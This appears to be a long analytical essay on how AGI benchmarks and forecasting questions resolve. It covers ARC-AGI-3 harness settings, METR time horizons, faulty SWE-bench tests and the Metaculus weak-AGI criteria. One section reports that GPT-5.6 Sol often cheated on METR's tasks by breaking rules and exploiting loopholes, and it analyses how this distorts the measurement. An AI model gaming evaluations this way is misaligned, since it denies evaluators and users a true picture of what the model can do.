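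However, an unfamiliar method isn't necessarily shallow. Astra's shorthand records how a game works, and a player who knows the rules should handle a new level better than one who has memorized moves. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even in games it solved, but Astra's results proved this wrong.

### Whether the tested abilities represent the rest

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone who does well at vocabulary and puzzles, for example, will probably do fairly well at mental arithmetic too. Psychologists call the factor common to these scores *g*. AI systems may not follow the same pattern, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that researchers have debated whether AI is generally intelligent largely without using the literature on human testing.

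Astra's improvement over its predecessor varied widely across tests. OpenAI's table puts Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score more than 80 points above its predecessor's, although OpenAI changed two harness settings for Astra. Live Science reports that Astra only equalled its predecessor, at 61, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. Astra also fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. If all these tests measured one general ability, their scores should have moved together more closely.

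Some abilities hardly appear in benchmarks. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that even tests of long tasks usually end as soon as the agent reaches its goal. They show little about whether an agent can recover from unexpected failures or use one month's experience to do better the next, as someone running a shop must.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) goes further and argues that rising scores aren't evidence that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence, because available benchmarks don't cover them all. That seems too strong. If a system passes tests of half the requirements, that should raise our estimate of the probability that it meets all of them, even though it could still lack any of the untested ones.

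In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick uses the word "bottleneck" for a gap in AI's abilities that keeps it from doing a whole job. In one of his examples, language models can't yet replace therapists, whatever else they do well, because they are too agreeable when they should push back.

### Whether ARC's defenders moved the goalposts

In spring 2025, when o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a forum post presented that test, and later ARC-AGI-3, as a reminder that leading models were not AGI or close to it. The post described solving ARC-AGI-2 as necessary but not sufficient for AGI. It also predicted that at least one prominent AGI deadline would probably pass before any model solved the test. By September 2026, models had nearly solved it, and the 2027 deadlines had not yet passed.

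ARC Prize can seem to be moving the goalposts when it warns that Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove AGI. The benchmarks have "AGI" in their name, and sceptics cited low scores as evidence that AGI was far away. When the scores rose, the designers started work on a harder test. If low scores count as evidence against AGI but high scores don't count as evidence for it, the benchmarks can only support the sceptics' view.

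The defence against the charge of moving the goalposts is that nobody changed the conditions for success after they had been met. ARC Prize stated this limit when it launched ARC-AGI-3, and the forum post stated it for ARC-AGI-2 while models were still failing that benchmark. A condition can be necessary without being sufficient, just as a learner driver must be able to read a number plate from a distance but must also show that they can drive.

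ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that can't learn even one such skill doesn't meet that definition, but solving any finite number of puzzles wouldn't prove that a system does.

A pass can be strong evidence of AGI even though, as the defence says, it isn't proof. If someone thinks a new system has a 10% chance of being AGI, and that any AGI would certainly pass a particular test, how much a pass should raise that estimate depends on how many systems that fall short of AGI would pass too. If half of them would, a pass should raise the estimate to about 18%. If only one in a hundred would, it should raise it to about 92%. In both cases, a fail should lower the estimate to zero. So anyone who believed in 2025 that only AGI was likely to solve ARC-AGI-2 should have either become much more confident that Astra is AGI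 or admitted misjudging the test. o3's score of 3% may have shown that o3 wasn't AGI, but it was a poor predictor of how soon models would improve.

An AGI might not score 95% on ARC-AGI-2. Ordinary people average about 60%, so a system could match them and still fall far short. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that a model's failure on tasks that people can do is not evidence that it lacks an ability altogether, because abilities come in degrees and people have them unequally. A blind person would fail a test of coloured grids on a screen, but that would not show that they lacked general intelligence.

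### Tests of computer work and effects on output

Tests of computer work, such as AutomationBench, are closer than grid puzzles to what Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project predicted, and Astra scored much lower on them. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes more than 1,000 tasks in 55 subfields, developed with over 250 industry experts. On the hardest tier, the systems tested fully completed fewer than 1% of tasks on average. That average covers several models and only one tier, so it isn't directly comparable with Astra's score.

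The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI can complete. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system completed 2.5% when the index came out and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. OpenAI's table lists the same model at 89.2% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A high score on these puzzles therefore does not show that a model can complete most freelance projects.

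These scores are also rising quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for the company's newest public model, and no other model in its table scores above 21.3%. The figure is Anthropic's own. Given what happened with ARC-AGI-2, a low score on the index in 2026 is weak evidence of the score at the end of 2027.

Another kind of evidence is how much AI changes what people produce. For example, METR estimates that Anthropic's AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the true factor could be as high as three. That is a large effect, but it measures people working with AI, so it doesn't show what the AI could do alone.

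Small economic effects are weak evidence that AI lacks general ability. Sceptics such as Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Both date from 2025, before the strongest current models. Output also depends on more than ability. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick notes that even if AI finds promising drugs much faster, clinical trials still have to recruit patients and follow them over time.

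### Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2

Benchmarks rarely test how a system copes when someone changes their mind or asks an awkward follow-up question. Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, suggested that OpenAI should have let Astra take reporters' questions at its launch. Mollick tested Fable 5.2 in a similar way before its public release, giving it long, unusual tasks and describing the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs.

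Fable did some of the tasks impressively. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control a small keyboard that Mollick could find no public instructions for, and wrote six games for it. When he told it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had written it. But he stopped the trial before the business took any money, so it didn't show whether Fable could run the business.

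Fable's mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. For a research paper, it found that new company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% after the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also didn't preregister the study, though Mollick had asked it to. No human has fully checked the results. When Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless, and Fable didn't detect that problem.

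He concluded that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI". The trial's main strength is that developers are unlikely to have trained a model on tasks like these. Its main weakness is that one person chose the tasks and judged most of the results, and no human experts did the same tasks for comparison. The label is also loose, since Willison (2025) quotes Mollick describing o3 and Gemini 2.5 as a form of "Jagged AGI" in April 2025, when o3 could solve about 3% of ARC-AGI-2.

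His findings about judgement are more convincing because other testers found similar problems. Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* (2026) describes a paper written by the earlier Fable 5 as superficially very good, but too reliant on secondary sources and of uncertain originality. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's own documentation for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For instance, the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work.

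### The argument that AI already has human-level intelligence

In February 2026, months before Astra's release, Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their main argument about method, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that people infer one another's understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside one another's heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up. Chen and colleagues want machines to be judged by the same standard.

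Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Turing's test requires. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that people get credit for general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

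They also reject several common requirements for general intelligence. They argue that it doesn't have to be free of errors, since people have false memories and biases, and that it doesn't require mastery of every field, since no individual has that. Nor, they argue, does it require a body or goals of its own. This is the strongest part of their case, because if most adults would fail a test, passing it can't be necessary for having the general intelligence of an ordinary adult.

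Some replies concern the definition of general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term people often use for something more demanding. In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the requirement of a body as a bias towards humans, even though some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body.

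Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, whereas exams and conversations test narrow abilities in controlled conditions. Fable 5's 15.8% on freelance projects gives their argument some support. But most people would do badly on that test too, because few could complete projects in trades other than their own. The score may not be low compared with a typical adult's, but it is very low compared with that of a group of professionals who each work in their own field. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which reference group to use.

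Others object that good behaviour isn't enough. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's argument to functionalism, a theory of mind that he thinks has shaped ideas about AI since Turing. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also at Daily Nous, imagined a look-up table containing a good reply to every possible typed message. It would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks people can infer intelligence from another person's behaviour partly because they know a human brain produced it, and that this reason doesn't apply to computers.

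In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that a known mechanism, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, is enough to explain what a language model does. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that condition, since a complete account of how it works would explain everything it does. By the same reasoning, humans would seem to stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists fully understood the brain.

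Maudlin's objection is harder to answer if the question is whether a machine is intelligent. It matters less for the claims about 2027, which are mostly about what AI will be able to do. A look-up table that could do everything in Anthropic's description of powerful AI, including work that matches a Nobel Prize winner's, would make Anthropic's prediction true whether or not the table was intelligent.

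## How test conditions and revisions change a score

ARC Prize reported two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, in a single post and on the same hidden set of games. A benchmark score is incomplete without its test conditions, such as what the model could remember, how the testers counted cheating, and which version of the test they used, because any of these can decide how a forecasting question resolves.

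### What Astra could remember between moves

An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number a typical person took, rather than measuring the share of games the model solves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

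During a game, the harness repeatedly sends the model the state of the board and prompts it for an action. Nothing carries over from one request to the next unless the harness preserves it. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, this second harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

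The two headline figures also come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. Astra's 62.7% is from the "max" setting and its 99.9% is from "high".

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
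| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 36 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than in the Standard harness at "max" reasoning effort, and 45 points higher at "high". Effort affects the score a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra at "none" effort in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run also cost about a third less than the Standard run.

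The dispute over memory began before Astra, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

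Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits it did in its launch coverage. Those scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement, but of 55 points instead of 92.

### Which harness is the fairer test

The main argument for the Standard harness is that every company's model gets the same minimal interface, so differences in score should come from the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. An agent that can't work out which facts to write down has a weakness, even if its developer can build software to compensate for it.

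Harnesses can also contain a lot of human ingenuity. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. In July 2026, before Astra's release, they reported a score of about 99% on the public games. But when a game scored below 80, they reran it with a second model and kept the better result, and ARC Prize has not verified the overall score.

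The Provider Adapter harness is different because its features weren't made for ARC-AGI-3. In his response to OpenAI, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. OpenAI trains its models to draw on their earlier reasoning and sells them in products that preserve it. The Standard harness therefore tests Astra under conditions in which few customers would use it.

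ARC Prize's testing policy gives some support to this view. ARC Prize tries to test people and AI systems under the same procedure, so that neither has extra information or context. The people who set the human baseline could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move is at a disadvantage they didn't have.

The Standard harness seems better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter harness better for measuring what a company's AI can do. Nobody who made the claims about 2027 said AI would have to work without its usual memory, so 99.9% is the more relevant score for those claims, whatever it shows about general ability.

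"Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 depends on which baseline is used. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but the score penalizes extra moves and unfinished levels, so OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) uses a human baseline of 95.4%. A model that scored 60% would be above human level by OpenAI's estimate but far below it by Bedi's baseline.

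### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon depends on test conditions too, and on a statistical estimate. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and measures how consistently it completes each one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR then calculates the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete half the time. The length is the time a person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading the horizon as how long the model can keep running.

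METR fits a curve to the results because models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here, p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is one half, whatever the value of k.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at just under an hour for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%. If we round these to 60 and 15 minutes, k is 1 and the formula becomes 1 / (1 + t/60). The model would have a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds, although the curve is unlikely to be accurate that far from the 50% point.

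The question of whether a model has "a time horizon of at least 30 minutes" would resolve yes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a 50% success rate and no at 80%. The 50% figure is easier to estimate because a few wrongly marked tasks change it less than the 80% figure. But an employer would rarely accept a worker who fails half the time, so a higher success rate is closer to what people mean when they say that AI can do a job.

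Horizon estimates are highly uncertain even for a well-behaved model. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A question with a three-hour threshold would resolve "no" on the central estimate, although the true horizon could easily be longer.

### When the model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to measure because it often broke the rules or exploited loopholes in the tasks. METR (2026) detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The result depended mostly on how the evaluators treated those attempts. R&D World reports the three estimates, and the last column applies them to a hypothetical question about whether the time horizon exceeds a 40-hour working week.

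| Cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | More than 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | no |
| Left out | about 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) | yes, but very uncertain |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | yes |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how often a model does the work it was asked to do. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so 11.3 hours could underestimate what Sol can do.

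Counting the same attempts as successes can overstate the model's ability, because finding a loophole can be much easier than doing the task. It also puts the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer notes that leaving the attempts out removes data from some of the most informative tasks. This widens the interval so much that its upper end is nearly 900 times its lower end, whereas the ratio for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was less than five.

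METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If a question asked for "METR's estimate" of Sol's horizon, one resolver could reasonably answer 11.3 hours because that figure follows METR's usual rule, while another could refuse to answer because METR had declined to endorse any figure.

### Faulty test questions

A benchmark can also mark correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects and grades each solution by running tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

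OpenAI found faulty tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A programmer who solved every problem correctly, but not in the way those tests expected, would score about 84%. So if a forecasting question set the bar for expert programming at 90%, a real expert could fall short. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models got wrong, where faults were most likely.

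The same audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model might therefore pass a faulty test because it remembered the original solution, while a better programmer who had never seen it failed. With both problems present, adding a few points for the faulty questions would not correct a score. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

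### When testers revise the test or the result

Correcting a benchmark makes it a better test but can leave an existing forecasting question without a clear answer. In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier, which originally had 50 problems, has 43 in the corrected version.

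Suppose someone had asked in 2025 whether a model would score 90% on that tier. The model would have needed 45 correct answers on the original set but only 39 on the corrected one. If the question had been worded as "at least 45 problems", no model could meet that threshold on the corrected set, which has fewer than 45 problems. The resolver would have to choose between a set with known errors and one that didn't exist when people made their forecasts.

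Testers can also change a result without changing the tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected its time-horizon calculation, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A published horizon of ten hours could have fallen to eight with no change in the model's performance. If a question had set the threshold at nine hours, its outcome would depend on whether the first published figure or the latest one counted.

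The first ARC-AGI-3 results changed too. At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%, according to Noqta. ARC Prize revised its paper in April and put Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. The change reversed the result for anyone who had bet on which company would have the best launch score, but it was trivial for judging whether AI was close to solving the benchmark.

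The released version of a model sometimes differs from the tested version with the same name. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC-AGI within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it confirmed that the model was different from the one described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The 87.5% score therefore applies to a model that OpenAI never released to the public, run at a cost that few customers would have paid.

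### Ninety percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026

Suppose a question asks, "Will an AI score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" and gives no further rules. These are some of the ways a resolver could read Astra's result:

| Reading of the question | Astra's result | Does Astra settle it as yes? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, any effort | 62.7% | no |
| Provider Adapter harness, any effort | 99.9% | yes |
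| Either harness, whichever score is higher | 99.9% | yes |
| Either harness, for no more than $10,000 | no run cheap enough | no |

ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run on the hidden games at $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* stated in September that it showed only systems that cost less than that. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332, but ARC Prize published Astra's scores anyway. A resolver who follows the written policy could therefore reach a different answer from one who accepts the published scores.

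The official score could mislead a resolver, because ARC Prize's *Results* did not name the harness used. In late November 2026, it listed a single ARC-AGI-3 figure for each model, with 99.95% for GPT-6, the family that includes Astra, and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Those figures would resolve the question as yes. But Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable scored only 79% in the Standard harness, which was a new high for that harness but still 11 points short of the threshold.

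The question's date also matters. Someone writing it in spring 2026 would probably have had ARC Prize's official harness in mind, because ARC Prize barred custom harnesses and had not yet begun to report a separate Provider Adapter score. That reading favours resolving the question as no on Astra's result. But the writer may have just wanted to know whether AI would master the games, and Astra did master them when it could remember its own reasoning. Both readings are reasonable, and forecasters could have relied on either.

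Most importantly, the question should have specified either "in the Standard harness" or "in the Provider Adapter harness". Without a cost limit, either phrase would have been enough to decide what Astra's result meant. The question also needed to name the hidden games, which ARC Prize calls the Semi-Private set. Otherwise, a resolver who accepted self-reported scores on the public games could have answered yes in July, when Zeng and colleagues announced their score of 99%.

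Adding the word "verified" wouldn't necessarily have excluded public scores, and a forecaster who knew all the scores could still have lost the bet by misunderstanding the word. Bedi describes a 100% score on the public games as "verified by an official ARC scorecard", while ARC Prize reserves its own "Verified" label for results it has checked on the hidden games.

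## AGI questions decided by a fixed list of tests

A single test condition can decide a question that relies on one benchmark, like the one about ARC-AGI-3. A question writer can instead list several different tests and require one system to pass them all. The forecasting platform Metaculus has two long-running questions of this kind, and people often quote the median forecasts as the expected date of AGI.

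### The four tests for "weakly general AI"

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had about 1,800 forecasters by October 2026. It asks for the date when someone announces a system that has passed four tests:

1. A Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges held typed conversations and tried to tell programs from people.
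2. A score of at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can explain. In "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the piano, but if the last word is "narrow", "it" is the door.
3. A score at the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam. In 2016 that was 600 out of 800. The system must work from images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
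4. Learning the 1980s Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, and exploring all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

One unified system has to pass all four tests, which rules out a bundle of four specialist programs. The system should be able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game.

### What AI systems have shown on each test

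In February 2026, Ethan Mollick wrote on X that AI had met three of the four conditions, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But these are three different models, and the single-system clause requires one system to meet every condition. A newer model could probably match all three results, but someone would have to test it.

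GPT-4.5's result comes from a study in which each judge chatted with a person and an AI, then picked which one was the person. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. The models did much worse without a prompt telling them to play a particular character. The chats lasted only five minutes. In a forum discussion, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one commenter thought language models still struggled with ordinary business tasks that most people could do in that time, which a judge might use to identify the AI.

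Whether this study matches a Loebner silver medal is a matter of judgement. The contest last ran in 2019, no program ever won the silver, and no organizer remains to rule on a new experiment. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Loebner test was the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, in which people try to make the system fail.

Mollick may have credited the wrong model for the Winograd schemas. GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original set and under 80% on WinoGrande, a larger and harder version. Later models have done better, and the Winograd condition is probably the least disputed of the four.

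GPT-4 scored about 700 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the threshold. The limit on training data is a bigger problem. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, where practice SATs are common, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. A strict resolver might therefore have to reject every leading model, however good it is at mathematics, and the condition becomes harder to meet as training sets grow.

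The Atari game was an obstacle in 2025. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a trial of GPT-4o on seven difficult Atari games, with a prompt that only listed the available actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model correctly identified the need to fetch the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves. Conventional game-playing programs learn the moves by practice, but researchers usually let them play 200 million frames, which is about 926 hours at 60 frames a second, and the Metaculus question allows only 100 hours.

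An undated blog post, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, argues that AI has already met the Atari condition in spirit. Its author built a simplified game of the same kind for Operator, an early OpenAI agent that controls a computer. Operator worked out most of the game but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see itself climbing. It finished only after the author explained what was happening. Counting this as a pass seems too generous, since the author removed much of what made the original hard and then helped. The post also lists a two-hour Turing test among the conditions, but that test belongs to Metaculus's stronger question.

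Newer models may be able to pass. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people took, but those games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. A tester could pause Montezuma's Revenge between moves, which the phrase "the equivalent of" 100 hours seems to allow. Metaculus still listed the question as open in late October 2026.

### The stronger question and Barnett's Turing test

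Metaculus's other question asks about the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, uses the same criteria. One system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose it;
- assemble a detailed model car, equivalent to a 1:8 scale Ferrari kit, from written instructions when given suitable robot hardware;
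- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

This question was also open in late October. The multiple-choice test is the easiest part for current models. The model car task tests physical skill, which most claims about 2027 leave out because an AI can do research or office work without hands. A system could therefore fulfil the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 without resolving this question.

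Forecaster Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* uses one much more carefully specified test instead of a list. "Long" means at least two hours. "Informed" means that the judges and human contestants understand current AI and how it tends to fail. "Adversarial" means that they all try to stop the AI from passing.

The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human contestants. With five human contestants, it would pass if half the judges thought one of those people was most likely the machine. Metaculus's administrators decide whether the test was well designed.

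Barnett's rules remove most of the doubt about what counts as a pass, but they make the test hard to run. Ten judges and five contestants, all of whom know a lot about AI, would have to spend at least 30 hours in total. Someone would also have to recruit them and publish the result. Other questions rely on the same test. Manifold's *AGI When?*, the market behind the site's AGI countdown, refers traders to Barnett's question for testing criteria.

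### The cost of requiring every test

Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests, and that the results are independent. The chance that it passes all four is only 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The forecaster should therefore expect the question to resolve no, despite expecting the system to pass each individual test.

Real results are unlikely to be independent, because a better model tends to do better on everything. If the system passes or fails all four tests together, the chance of passing all of them is 80%. At the other extreme, if it never fails more than one, the chance is 20%.

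All of these figures assume that someone runs every test. Suppose a system is certain to pass all four if tested, but there is only a 30% chance that anyone will give it a proper Turing test before the deadline. The chance of the question resolving yes is then at most 30%, however much the system improves. If the system instead has an independent 80% chance of passing each test, the figure falls to about 12% (0.8⁴ × 0.3).

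When a question asks for a date, the same problem delays its resolution. If the chance that someone runs the missing test is 30% each year, the chance that it is run within two years is 51%. A forecaster who was sure that a capable system already existed in 2026 could then reasonably give 2028 as the median resolution date.

### Why the date for weak AGI moved

Metaculus's median forecast for weak AGI was once January 2026, about 25 years earlier than its forecast in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. More recent copies of the platform's pages show the date moving later and then earlier again.

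| Date of the copy | Median for weak AGI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | about 20 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 10 months |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast moved 16 months later, even though the models improved greatly. The forecasters may have come to doubt that anyone would run the remaining tests. But much, and perhaps all, of the change could have come from time passing without a result.

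In August 2025, the forecasters gave a 25% chance that weak AGI would arrive by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Drawing straight lines between those points gives about a 36% chance of arrival by late July 2026. It hadn't arrived by then, and the midpoint of the remaining 64% falls in mid-2029. Someone who had learned only that the question was still open after those eleven months should therefore have moved their median date to mid-2029. The forecasters moved theirs only to August 2028, which suggests that other news had led them to expect weak AGI sooner.

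The autumn forecasts also suggest that an unrun test is not the only obstacle. The median for weak AGI moved almost a year earlier between July and October, a period that included Astra's release. For the stronger question, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a median of about 2033 in February 2026. The median was still February 2033 in Metaculus's June copy, but by late October it was November 2030. If ability no longer mattered, better models would hardly have changed either date, unless forecasters expected them to prompt someone to run the tests.

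But forecasters do pay attention to the individual clauses. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system requirement. Metaculus's October forecast put a 25% probability on a date before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought a qualifying system already existed and Metaculus would recognize it later. Others may not have updated old predictions.

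The obstacle is probably ability for some items and testing for others. The Turing test and the SAT mainly lack an organizer and proof of what was in the training data, and a better model wouldn't provide either. But a hobbyist could run the Atari game, and a success would get attention, so the lack of a well-known success is some evidence that models can't do it yet. This is weak evidence for models released in the autumn of 2026, because people have had little time to try them.

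Forecasters didn't seem to regard the game as a distant goal. In a November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), the median forecast from 62 people was that AI would learn it in under 30 minutes by April 2026. The two questions may set different standards for having learned the game, but 30 minutes is far less than the 100 hours allowed here.

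### The 2022 bet on benchmark thresholds

A list can also require only some of its tests. In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. They would win if no more than one of the following happened by a deadline:

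- an AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU;
- an AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- an AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS at the first attempt;
- an AI shows it can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
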